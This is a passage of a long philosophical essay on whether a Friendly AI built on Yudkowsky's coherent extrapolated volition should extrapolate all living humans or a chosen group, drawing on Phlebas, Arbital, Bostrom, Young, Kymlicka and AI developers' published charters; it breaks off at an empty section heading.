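# Whether a Friendly AI Should Serve Humanity as a Whole or Particular Groups, and Whether Either Imposes Values on Later Generations

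## Friendly AI, extrapolated volition and the question of whose values count

Friendly AI means a very powerful artificial intelligence that reliably benefits humans and does not harm them. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to any AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including AIs far beyond human ability. He was describing outward behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not feel anything like human friendship.

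*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides the work of building a Friendly AI into three problems: keeping the AI's goals stable while it rewrites its own code, finding a framework for those goals that does not wipe out the human species, and choosing something nice for the AI to do. Yudkowsky did not think the third problem was the hardest, or the one to solve first, but a team that gets the engineering right and then gives the AI a bad task has still failed.

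Several apparent ways around the choice have problems. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with giving an AI a short list of moral principles by treating human motivation as a sum of 245 components, U1(x) to U245(x), though he added that human minds do not really run on such functions. If the programmers roughly copy only the first ten, the AI disregards the other 235 and might protect people from harm by sacrificing their liberty. Telling the AI to work out what is right is also not enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that a programmer has to supply a question a computer can answer, and that the word "right" alone does not do this. A team could instead leave everything to humanity, but as Yudkowsky put it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the team would still have to define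 what counts as humanity's answer.

### How the extrapolation works

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for defining a Friendly AI's goals. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree.

The idea of extrapolated volition starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his volition, meaning what he would choose with better knowledge and reflection, is box B. Knowing his volition does not settle how to help him. A friend could hand over box B, advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes, or let him choose badly so that he learns to take more care.

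After the easier example of Fred and the boxes, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition is on the code of a Friendly AI. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he became. Even so, some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips, though he has never heard of either.

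The definition describes the route from the present person to the extrapolated one in a series of conditions:

- *Knew more.* The AI corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes. Yudkowsky's 2001 book has a political version: on an imaginary planet, one party insists on driving on the left and the other on driving on the right, and both really want fewer accidents. Once they know which side is safer, there is nothing left to fight about.
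- *Thought faster.* Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought he would see, and prefer, a simpler way. The phrase also covers thinking better.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With the hatred reduced he would be horrified at the plan, so the killing is no part of his volition.
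- *Had grown up farther together.* People change one another's minds. An extrapolation of each person alone in a padded cell would miss this, so the AI has to estimate how people would interact as they matured.

The last condition is the most relevant to groups, since people grow up in families, languages and religions. Arbital's summary leaves it out, listing greater knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge and self-control.

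Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation of someone's volition, and called them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and no extrapolation can improve on that. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, the present Fred would find the result incomprehensible.

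Distance matters because people have a bad record of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and that no one should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He allowed the AI to go further, with different precautions.

"Coherent" adds the condition that the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. In Arbital's example, people agree that they do not want to be eaten by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. Under the 2004 rules, the AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it leaves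 the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

### A first procedure that may replace itself

All of this describes an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs to work out what people want, which may then replace itself. The programmers don't have to get it exactly right, only good enough to work out what procedure people would want in its place. Yudkowsky allowed that the replacement might be a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the AI overlaying the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species (the settled positions people might reach after revising their values against one another). The AI then writes the new code that has the most coherent support among them and overwrites itself with it.

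Two days after writing the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he declared the paper "already obsolete" in its own text. The change mainly affected the coherence rules, which tied the AI's influence to the degree of agreement among people. If every change requires compromise, then so does removing that requirement, which makes the programmers' first draft very hard to replace. Yudkowsky now regarded the rules as an optional feature of the pleasant world that might or might not appear in the initial dynamic, so it is inaccurate to cite them as CEV's fixed design. He added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

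Yudkowsky kept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal but postponed it. Arbital treats CEV as unsuitable for a first AI and suggests that a project might agree on it as the target for its second. The first should be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out some limited job. CEV is harder because it is an open-ended mission that an AI would pursue on its own, it involves recursion, and expressions such as "know more" contain many value judgements that someone would have to teach the machine. In a note dated 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV probably was not a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate. The proposal is therefore best read as a description of an ideal answer, and critics who treat it as a ready engineering plan are addressing a position he no longer defends.

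### Three questions inside "humanity as one category"

CEV involves three separate decisions: who supplies the values, how the AI models those people, and how it combines what it finds. People often conflate these decisions when they describe CEV as treating humanity as a single category.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions are the input to the extrapolation. In CEV, it is every living human. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to start with the billions of people alive at the time and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. Arbital's version gives each person equal weight and includes very young children and uncontacted tribes. It excludes the dead and all nonhuman animals, mainly for fairness and to keep the peace among those now alive. Animals and people not yet born are outside the base, but the AI protects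 them if enough humans would want that on reflection.

Asked whether the AI would look for trends in humanity's recorded opinions, Yudkowsky said he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind, so "one category" is the wrong description of how the AI would model people. Ideally, the model would show what your opinions would become if someone gave you new knowledge, had you think for a year, and then let you grow up for fifty years.

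That was a change from Yudkowsky's 2001 scheme, which divided each human mind into a "panhuman" layer of traits that nearly everyone shares, a "Gaussian" layer of abilities and emotional strengths that vary along a bell curve, and a personality layer of beliefs and acquired ideas. The AI was to ground its values in the panhuman and Gaussian layers. It would represent each person's preference as a cloud in a space of possible events and overlay everyone's clouds. Selfish preferences, each centred on a different person, would thin out to almost nothing, while altruistic ones would pile up in the same place. This is close to pooling, which estimates one set of values from everyone's data and ignores group differences. An awkward consequence is that culture might count for little, because most of what separates a Hindu farmer from a Swedish atheist is in the personality layer, and Yudkowsky doubted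 that anything there would affect the final outcome.

The 2004 version kept some of this. Yudkowsky said that the detailed individual models define what the AI should approximate, but that an approximation that takes less computation might be enough. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition, without being able to say much about any one of them. The AI ultimately seeks the volition of a population, so a builder short of computing power could move from modelling individuals to modelling an average person. Whether that average serves everyone equally well would then be an empirical question.

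CEV produces a single output for everyone, drawn from the whole population, with no intermediate layer in which nations, faiths or classes have votes of their own. Yudkowsky wrote that the initial dynamic would not mention Democrats or Republicans, or which country gets Alsace-Lorraine. He also rejected an AI that gives each individual a separate wish. Somebody would have to fix in advance how the wishes interact, and the individuals would have no joint procedure for changing that arrangement if it was a bad one. People using a collective procedure could vote to replace it with an individual one, but he saw no way to make the reverse change.

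These decisions can vary independently. A company could extrapolate only its shareholders and model each of them carefully. A government could include everyone in the world, model them all as the same average citizen, and count its own nationals twice. Describing either system as "for humanity" or "for a group" leaves out most of what its builder decided.

### Favouring a group and recognising one

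One side argues that a Friendly AI must favour no class, nation or other group, because a machine powerful enough to shape the long-term future would impose the favoured group's present values on later generations without their consent. The other side replies that nobody can understand human beings without sorting them into categories, so an AI that ignores groups will misunderstand the people it is meant to serve.

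Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, came close to the first position, telling a critic that one civilisation has no more right than one individual to stamp itself permanently on the next billion years. Less than a year and a half earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had gone further in *One humanity, all in the same boat*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list: "There are no 'Indians'. There are no 'Afghani'. There are only humans." He argued that the happiness of an American programmer should count for no more than the happiness of an Indian one, a principle that relies on the categories his quotation, read literally, denies. On the same list, Russell (2001), in *Re: One humanity, all in the same boat*, saw no conflict between his views that people should deal with one another as individuals and that the world needs a diversity of cultures.

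A builder could accept both the reply about categories and the argument against favouritism. Favouring a group means giving some people's values more weight than others' in deciding what the AI does. Categorising means sorting people into kinds to describe or predict them, which by itself gives nobody more weight. To work out what Fred would want, the AI should know that he is a hunter-gatherer and what his people believe about the world. It can use all of that and still count Fred as one person, like everyone else in the base. The reply about categories concerns how the AI models people, while the argument against favouritism concerns who is in the base and how their wishes are combined.

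The two can still interfere with each other in practice. Under CEV's 2004 coherence rules, a wish with high spread has less influence, and spread comes partly from the AI's own ignorance. Suppose the AI models city-dwellers well and Fred's people poorly. The volitions it extrapolates for Fred's people will have higher spread and so less influence, which gives the city-dwellers extra weight that no programmer decided to give them.

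## The case for all of humanity and the case for a chosen group

A builder can also give some people extra weight on purpose, most simply by leaving everyone else out of the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky opposed this and gave several arguments for including every living human. His arguments about fairness would apply even to a builder with no rivals, while those about avoiding conflict depend on how much power the excluded people have.

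### Fairness and the case of Dennis

The first argument is that each programmer of the first Friendly AI should get one vote, the same as anyone else. Its premises are that the programmers will be ordinary people who happened to get there first, and that getting there first gives nobody a right to a larger say over everyone else's future. Yudkowsky treated the question as one of professional ethics and did not derive the second premise from anything deeper. Someone who thinks that inventors own what they invent would reject that premise.

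The conclusion only limits what programmers may do for themselves. A programmer who kept no vote and gave every vote to the thousand wisest people would not violate it. Yudkowsky objected to that on separate grounds, arguing that programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into a search for leaders are "taking over the world by proxy."

The second argument is a reply to an objection about a man called Dennis, who thinks fairness means that he should own the world outright. Dennis would call CEV unfair. Yudkowsky noticed that people always raised this on Dennis's behalf and never on their own, so he asked what they themselves wanted him to do:

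1. The builder will listen to advice about whose volition to extrapolate, but deletes the adviser's own name from it first.
2. With that name gone, an adviser gains nothing by recommending that one person should own the world, because the person would be somebody else.
3. So even a completely selfish adviser does best to recommend a general rule under which the builder ignores people like Dennis.

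Yudkowsky thought the general rule was that everyone counts, but the three steps don't establish this. The rule "extrapolate only scientists" names no individual, yet a scientist could recommend it and benefit from it.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

The third argument partly closes this gap. People used to ask Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He first answered that a careless al-Qaeda team would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as a careless university lab might cover it in smiley faces, and that the lab would probably get there first. He then imagined a very unusual al-Qaeda team, able to solve the engineering and cautious enough to fear that its own mistakes would spoil the future it wanted, in which Islam spreads across the stars. This team kept all of al-Qaeda's morals, including the wish to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate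 women to men.

One of the programmers imagines an atheist American Jew writing a superintelligence and asks what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there, but another points out that he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from errors he doesn't know he is making. They could persuade him to accept it by showing him that he would want them to follow the same advice.

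Yudkowsky thought that Muslims who expect everyone to come round to Islam eventually would tell an atheist building a Friendly AI to distrust his present self and extrapolate a wiser one. They would not fully trust the wiser self either, so they would tell him to include the whole world, since they could hardly ask him to include only Muslims. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam.

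The argument for including everyone is that any builder may be wrong about basic moral questions in ways the builder cannot detect, and that the only advice that helps with this is advice that builders who disagree would give one another. No builder would advise an opponent to include only the opponent's side, but opposing builders would advise one another to include everyone, so the builder should include everyone. The same requirement rules out the scientists, because al-Qaeda would not accept them as judges of the future of Islam.

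The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise such as educating girls only up to ninth grade, but both could accept CEV, because each believes that better-informed, less biased people would come to agree with him or her. Bostrom also proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

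In both stories the two sides agree because they make opposite predictions. At least one of them is wrong, so they might stop agreeing once they see the result. Arbital gives an example with two honest scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants the AI to be given the other's figure or one in between. They can still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass. Arbital notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

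But the electron has a mass, so one of the two scientists is mistaken. Arbital accepts that people probably don't all have the same moral questions in mind, and that Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. If so, the Taliban member or the humanist could lose under CEV without being mistaken about anything.

### Avoiding a fight over the AI

The fourth argument is that the builder should count everyone in the AI's starting point because that gives people less to fight over. It assumes that if an AI will serve whoever sets its starting point, everyone has a reason to seize or sabotage the project, and that such a fight would be disastrous. Yudkowsky was unsure how far this argument went. He set aside projects run by people like Dennis and projects too careless to suspect themselves of error, and said he didn't know whether the rest would still have anything to fight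 over. He thought that as long as those projects were unsure whether they disagreed, they could agree not to care.

The fifth argument is that everyone's volition is a Schelling point, game theorists' term for a solution that people choose without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it. In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she has to convince them that her volition is more likely than Bob's to match theirs. If that is their standard, they might as well have the AI count everyone's volition. The premises are that any smaller group needs a justification that the people outside it would accept, and that no smaller group has one. The conclusion is that people will settle on everyone alive now, because that group leaves out no living person who could object.

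A commenter on Arbital's article disputes this, saying that someone could just as well argue for equal weight for every creature the AI can extrapolate, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to present influence, which the rich might prefer. The commenter doesn't think any of these options is obvious enough to stop people from arguing for the others.

The same comment makes a more damaging point. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. Equal weight instead takes influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are among the people best placed to wreck the project.

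The two kinds of argument can therefore support different bases. A builder who only wanted peace would give a great deal to governments and investors and nothing to an uncontacted tribe. Arbital includes uncontacted tribes and small children on the grounds that it is nasty to ignore living people because they are powerless, and that they will have to live in the future the AI creates. It adds that their relatives might take offence and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. Only those last two reasons concern conflict, and the tribe's relatives could not act on their offence.

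### The case for a chosen group

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (Phlebas, 2011), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer, gives the fullest argument for selection. Phlebas accepted CEV as the best available proposal and considered four versions: extrapolating everyone together, each person separately, a single person, or a limited group. Phlebas rejected separate extrapolations because, as Yudkowsky had argued, nobody could later rewrite how they fit together. Phlebas also rejected using a single person, who might turn out to be a psychopath, a risk that falls as the group grows. Of the two remaining versions, Phlebas preferred the limited group and suggested Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners.

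The first reason to choose a small group is practical. The AI needs detailed information about people's minds before it can act for them. A project that can scan one brain might not be able to afford to scan seven billion, and some people would refuse. If a project overturned the world's economic and political order to get all the scans, and the AI then found no coherent answer and shut itself down, few people would support a second attempt. The same failure with the Nobel laureates would waste only money and some of their time.

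Phlebas also expected a small group to be easier to extrapolate. People with similar ideas and few conflicting goals produce less spread (unpredictability) and less muddle (self-contradiction), so the first version is more likely to produce an output. This matters because any delay gives careless teams more time to finish an AI that is friendly to nobody.

Phlebas had two further reasons for preferring the laureates. Yudkowsky had admitted that most people might not turn out to be kind when extrapolated, and Phlebas had more confidence that the laureates would. Phlebas also feared that humanity's average would lose some of the finer human values, such as delight in understanding the real world. A universal CEV might then choose a poor, though not evil, future, such as permanent mindless pleasure. Extrapolating people as if they knew more and had grown up together might prevent this, but Phlebas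 did not want to rely on the programmers getting those parts perfect.

Phlebas thought the unfairness of being left out was "a drop in the ocean" next to the joy and suffering at stake, and that the first procedure might later add more people to its own base.

Even someone who cares equally about everyone might favor the selective version. If programmers could do a good job with a thousand similar minds but only a bad job with seven billion varied ones, the selective version might come closer to what humanity wants. One commenter replied that a competent AI would discover this for itself and use the smaller group as a shortcut. Phlebas answered that the AI starts from the programmers' definition of "knowing more", so a bad definition could lead it to a bad result that it has no reason to correct. This is a fair reply, but it applies to the selective version too, where the people left out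 have no vote with which to correct the mistake.

The Nobel laureates are a weak choice. Commenters on the post pointed out that they differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which the extrapolation already gives everyone, and that great science is not known to go with good character. Another commenter suggested a lottery, which answers most of the practical objection without favouring anyone. In a random sample of 10,000 people, the estimated share who hold some view would usually be within about one percentage point of the true share. But a people that makes up one in 100,000 of humanity would probably have no members in the sample, since the expected number is 0.1.

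A commenter on the post also questioned the value of obvious choices. The commenter imagined aliens who isolate every human, ask each one to name a moral spokesman for the species, and then kill everyone who did not vote for the winner. Many people would name the Pope because they would expect others to name him, even if they wouldn't want to live under his extrapolated volition. The ease of agreeing on an option is no evidence that it is good, whether the option is "everyone alive now" or Nobel laureates.

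### Whether the al-Qaeda case needs a veil of ignorance

Phlebas took the al-Qaeda case to be a veil-of-ignorance argument, in which people choose rules as though they did not know who they would turn out to be, and rejected it because no such veil exists. Phlebas would prefer al-Qaeda to extrapolate all of humanity rather than its own chosen group, which would be worse. But Phlebas also judged the Nobel laureates to be better than humanity as a whole, and saw no reason to ignore that judgement.

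This works against the Dennis argument, which does require advisers to leave out something they know, their own names. It is less effective against the al-Qaeda argument. The programmers in that story know who they are but not which of their convictions are mistaken, and real builders are in the same position. Al-Qaeda would choose clerics with the same kind of confidence that Phlebas has in choosing laureates.

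Some people do have better judgement than others, as Phlebas could reply, but the builder needs a way to identify them that does not rely on the judgement being checked. A good record of predictions would help with factual questions. It is much harder to say what would count as a good record on the ultimate aims of a civilisation.

### Wanting only one's own values

In the comments under Phlebas's post, a participant called wedrifid did not want the AI to extrapolate the volition of psychopaths or suicidal fanatics. When challenged, wedrifid said that the ideal AI would extrapolate "only MY volition". Wedrifid saw including other people as a way to get their cooperation, which made most sense with people whose goals were compatible. Wedrifid denied that this was egoism, because a person's own values can already include a great deal of concern for others.

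Another commenter considered three cases, in which humanity's extrapolated volition is identical to the builder's, different but compatible with it, or in conflict with it. The builder loses nothing by using his own volition in the first two cases and gains by using it in the third, so by his own standards it is never the worse choice. The commenter also said that a builder should convince others that he would use humanity's volition, since this would make them more likely to help. Anyone who knew that a builder reasoned this way would have good reason not to believe his promises.

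The three cases are hard to fault as an account of what the builder would prefer, but they do not settle what he may rightly do to other people. Yudkowsky separated the two questions. He said that his own moral philosophy might not agree with humanity's extrapolated volition, and that implementing CEV was just his attempt "not to be a jerk." The two questions have the same answer only for a builder who wants other people to have a say as well as to fare well, because his own volition would hand the decision over to them.

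Arbital admits that CEV's own rules raise a version of this problem. One reason it gives for leaving animals out of the base is that including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, people's extrapolated volitions could add them later. Another is that people can care about animals without giving them votes, and animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrifying. An AI project's contributors could use the same arguments to leave out the rest of humanity. Arbital's remaining reason is political, since other humans can support the project, let it go ahead or get angry about it, and animals can't. The case for including all humans therefore rests partly on their power, which the fairness argument was supposed to avoid relying on.

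### Values that survive reflection

Much of the case for selection depends on whether people would still disagree after learning more and thinking longer. In the comments on Phlebas's post, one commenter thought that even a suicidal fanatic wants freedom, justice, friendship and security, but has chosen a terrible way to get them and would choose a better one if he knew more. Wedrifid refused to assume that extrapolation would make people with very different preferences compatible, and called it suicidally naive to build an AI on that assumption.

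Neither had evidence that could settle the matter, but wedrifid has a point about the definitions. "Knew more" would not change someone whose cruelty did not depend on factual errors, and "were more the people we wished we were" would change him only if he wished to be kinder. Yudkowsky guessed that most people have some such wish but called his evidence worthless, and he allowed that a selfish majority might outvote a kind minority.

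He replied to people who think the rest of humanity is no good that they must be comparing humanity with something better. The idea of that better thing came from a human mind, he argued, so an AI could find it there too. This shows that the critic has the better standard, but not that most other people have it or would adopt it on reflection.

Samantha Atkins, who sent Yudkowsky questions about the 2004 CEV proposal, suggested that the best vision of the future might belong to only one person or a small group, and that most people might come to share it only once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that CEV is supposed to find exactly what most people would want once they were wise enough. He argued that to judge what is "best", the AI has to start with people's present judgements of what is wise and work up from there, because it has no other source. If humanity's best people aren't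 good enough as they are, he said, the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

This deals with a rare vision that others would eventually accept, but not with one that most people would reject however long they thought, even though it is the best available. Anyone who wants to protect the second kind has to explain how a builder could tell it apart from a rare delusion before the AI is running.

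### A builder who is sure of winning

The advice argument has little force against a builder who is certain to succeed. Dennis's advisers can refuse to recommend him, but he does not need a recommendation if he already controls the AI. Yudkowsky does not seem to have expected the argument to persuade Dennis, since he addressed it to third parties and excluded people like Dennis before asking what the remaining projects would fight over.

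The anti-conflict argument depends on the odds of success. Suppose a builder scores a future run on his own values at 1, a future run on everyone's values at v, and failure at 0. He succeeds with probability p if he includes everyone, and with probability q if he builds the AI for himself and other people resist. He does better by including everyone when pv is greater than q, which means v must be greater than q/p. If p is 60% and q is 40%, v only has to be above two-thirds. If he is certain to succeed either way, q/p is 1, and he has no selfish reason to include anyone unless he likes both futures equally.

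The size of v depends on what the builder wants. The Arbital commenter who objected to equal weighting accepted that an advanced AI might create so much wealth that people who only want happy, normal lives would have little to fight over. A builder who wants only that would give up almost nothing by sharing. But many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and those preferences compete for resources. A builder who is merely greedy may therefore be easier to bring into an agreement than one who has ideals for the whole universe.

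The fairness argument and the al-Qaeda argument still apply to a builder who is sure to win, because neither depends on the chance of losing. However, the fairness argument requires him to accept that success gives him no special rights, and the al-Qaeda argument requires him to doubt his own values. A builder who is certain that he will win and that he is right has no reason to accept either argument.

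### Several builders at once

One commenter compared choosing a favourite group to defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The comparison works well if two builders are equally likely to finish first. For illustration, each builder might score a world run on his own group's values at 1, a world run on everyone's at 0.8, and a world run on his rival's at 0.

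| | B includes everyone | B favours B's group |
|---|---|---|
| A includes everyone | A 0.8, B 0.8 | A 0.4, B 0.9 |
| A favours A's group | A 0.9, B 0.4 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

Whatever B does, A scores higher by favouring A's group, and likewise for B. But if both favour their own groups, each expects 0.5 instead of the 0.8 they could have had. If n equally matched builders all do this, each expects 1/n, so the loss grows with the number of builders. The table also leaves out sabotage and rushed work, which would make the outcome worse when every builder favours its own group.

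Phlebas accepted this as a point in favour of including everyone, and said it would become important if other projects were likely to exist when a Friendly AI neared completion. The commenter answered that several already existed in 2011, including OpenCog, the company Numenta and the Blue Brain project's attempt to simulate a brain. Large companies now compete to build the most capable systems, so Phlebas's condition is much easier to meet.

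So favoring a chosen group defeats itself when every builder does it, but one builder can't solve the problem alone by including everyone. In the table, a builder gets the worst score by including everyone when the rival does not. Yudkowsky wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that does not help much if the other player is not an altruist. The builders would need a way to make binding promises or inspect each other's work. Arbital suggests that people could set up commitments and checks now, while nobody knows who will be in charge of the AI.

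Secrecy would make cheating easier. When Phlebas wrote that a plan to extrapolate only the programmers would never gain enough support, a commenter replied that the plan needed only stealth. Another answered that key people would refuse to take part and that the project's funders probably would not pay for it. This gives some protection, but it depends on whom the project employs.

Another commenter on the selective-CEV post argued that bargaining would stop short of including everyone. A builder who needs someone's help should offer that person a share, but the two of them would rather extrapolate only their own volitions than all of humanity's. The same is true each time they add someone, so the final group would be the builder and everyone who could have stopped him. That group could be large and varied, but it would still exclude most of the world's poor, as well as people not yet born.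 Competition gives builders a reason to include the powerful, but including everyone else takes a commitment to fairness or a wish for a simple rule.

### Whether including everyone is neutral

Even a builder who includes everyone has to choose a definition of volition. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final arrangements, each the best by its own standard, and he was prepared to accept any of them that made the world a nice place to live. He also pointed out that having a large effect on the future is not the same as trying to control it, since even a bird singing outside the programmers' window might change the fate of the species.

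He did set a limit on deliberate influence. If the first definition gave a terrible result, the programmers might try another, up to about three in all. Choosing among three results gives them 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought a team that needed so many attempts should rethink its whole strategy. This measure counts only the choice among the results and doesn't account for how the programmers picked the definitions. They might have left out one that other people would have preferred.

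The programmers could also switch the AI off, but they could not steer it. Arbital later turned this into a formal check, for the case where most people's extrapolated volitions would happily allow the enslavement of artificial beings:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. Their combined volition can approve or reject the first result but cannot edit it.
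3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power.
4. The contributors approve or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

This puts a chosen group inside a universal scheme. Arbital argues that nobody can fairly demand that builders use their own power to create something they would regret. It adds that people who think it is fine to act unilaterally cannot fairly complain when the builders unilaterally leave that part of them out. The contributors can bring about only three outcomes (the first result, the second, or a shutdown), so they have the same 1.6 bits. That is much less power than Phlebas's laureates would have, but nobody else gets it.

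Including everyone is therefore not neutral, but it does make it hard for builders to favour themselves, because they must commit to a procedure before knowing what it will produce. A builder who picks a small group knows a good deal about its members and can guess what they will want. This advantage of including everyone shrinks as builders get better at predicting the result, and it would disappear if they could run the extrapolation in private before deciding whether to adopt it.

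### What developers say they will do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that the company's main duty is to humanity, and promises to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The company's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Versions from 2025 say that humanity should control how AI is used and shaped, and that a model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. They also tell the model to consider the benefit of humanity when interpreting its rules, but not to act directly to benefit humanity unless instructed to.

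Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should consider the harm its behaviour could do to the company, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps people. Claude should also refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. One passage is close to CEV. If no universal ethics binds everyone, the company hopes Claude will be good by the standard of the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they develop in ways people endorse, provided such a consensus exists.

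These documents rule out a Dennis and any AI that openly puts its maker first. They do not specify whose values count when people disagree, or how much weight each person's values get. The companies wrote the documents and can revise them. A promise to benefit all of humanity leaves even more open, because it specifies who should gain but not who should decide. Phlebas, who wanted a small group of Nobel laureates to set the AI's course for everyone's good, could have signed that promise without changing the plan.

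## The case for representing groups and cultures separately

Some people object that humanity is too coarse a unit for an AI to serve, even if its builder counts every living person equally. They think that few wishes are common to everyone, and that people who try to describe what "humans" want tend to describe people like themselves. They would have an AI represent groups or cultures separately, or leave each of them room to run its own affairs.

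### What a universal standpoint leaves out

In *Polity and Group Difference*, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1989) made the argument about citizenship, long before anyone applied it to AI. She separated three meanings of "universal" citizenship: everyone is a citizen, citizens attend to what they have in common and set aside how they differ, and the same rules apply in the same way to every group. Women, workers, Jews and black people won citizenship by appealing to the equal worth of all persons. Young argued that focusing on common concerns and applying identical rules can work against including everyone, though many people had supposed that both would follow once everyone was included.

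CEV is universal in all three senses. It includes every living human, acts only where their extrapolated wishes agree, and gives each person the same weight. Young's argument supports including everyone but casts doubt on requiring agreement and on weighting each person equally.

Young (1990), in *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference*, argued against the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom's ideal of a society in which race and sex would matter as little as eye colour does now. Wasserstrom thought this ideal shows how arbitrary group distinctions are, gives a simple test of injustice, and leaves individuals free to live as they like. Young agreed that it had helped to win equal rights, but she objected to what happens afterwards, when the law treats everyone alike while groups still differ in power, language and habits.

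By then the privileged groups have already set the standards that everyone else has to meet. They don't notice that the standards suit them, so the standards look neutral, and newcomers who do badly look deficient. The newcomers may come to believe they are deficient. Young mentioned Chinese Americans who grow ashamed of their accents or their parents.

Her most detailed example is maternity leave. An employer with a gender-neutral policy might cover childbirth as a disability, along with anything else that stops a man or a woman from working. This policy seems neutral only to someone who assumes the normal worker is a man. Young objected that childbirth is usually a normal event in a healthy woman's life, and that a mother also needs leave to establish breastfeeding and a routine with her child.

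Young accepted that some such rules should be rewritten until they are neutral, but she thought others have no neutral version. Language is the standard example, because a parliament has to debate in some language.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka reached a similar conclusion from liberal premises in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that people need a range of options to live freely, and that they learn what those options are and why they matter through the language and institutions of their own culture. A state that runs its schools and courts in the majority's language supports the majority's culture, even if unintentionally. Kymlicka therefore defended self-government for national minorities such as the Québécois and indigenous peoples, exemptions and public support for immigrant and religious groups, and in some cases reserved places in political institutions. He valued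 a culture for what it does for its members, so he based the group's claims on the claims of its members.

These arguments are stronger against CEV's extrapolation than against its equal counting of individuals. Somebody has to define "knew more" and "had grown up farther together" before the AI can apply them. If the programmers picture a person who has thought well as a secular graduate, the AI will extrapolate a devout villager towards that picture and give the result one vote. Neither counting votes equally nor giving the villagers a block of votes as a group would correct this, because the AI would still be counting the extrapolated villagers. Giving different communities a say in the definitions would help more.

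### "The human" and the people it left out

In *Decoding digital prejudice*, Eleanor Drage makes a related complaint about calls to put "human values" at the centre of AI. She writes that people have used the concept of the human to impose the values of some as universal while excluding everyone else. She wants to make the concept richer and more inclusive rather than abandon it.

Boston Review's *Kantians in Every Culture* gives a recent example of such exclusion. Various cultures, and some mainstream human rights groups, have doubted whether gay and lesbian people properly belong in "the human." The essay argues that people always give "universal" its content under cultural conditions that differ from place to place.

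The example also counts against representing cultures separately. CEV includes a gay man in a hostile country because he is a living human, whatever his neighbours think of him. If the builder instead represented each culture through its official views, the man would depend on his neighbours to be included.

### Cultures without a shared core

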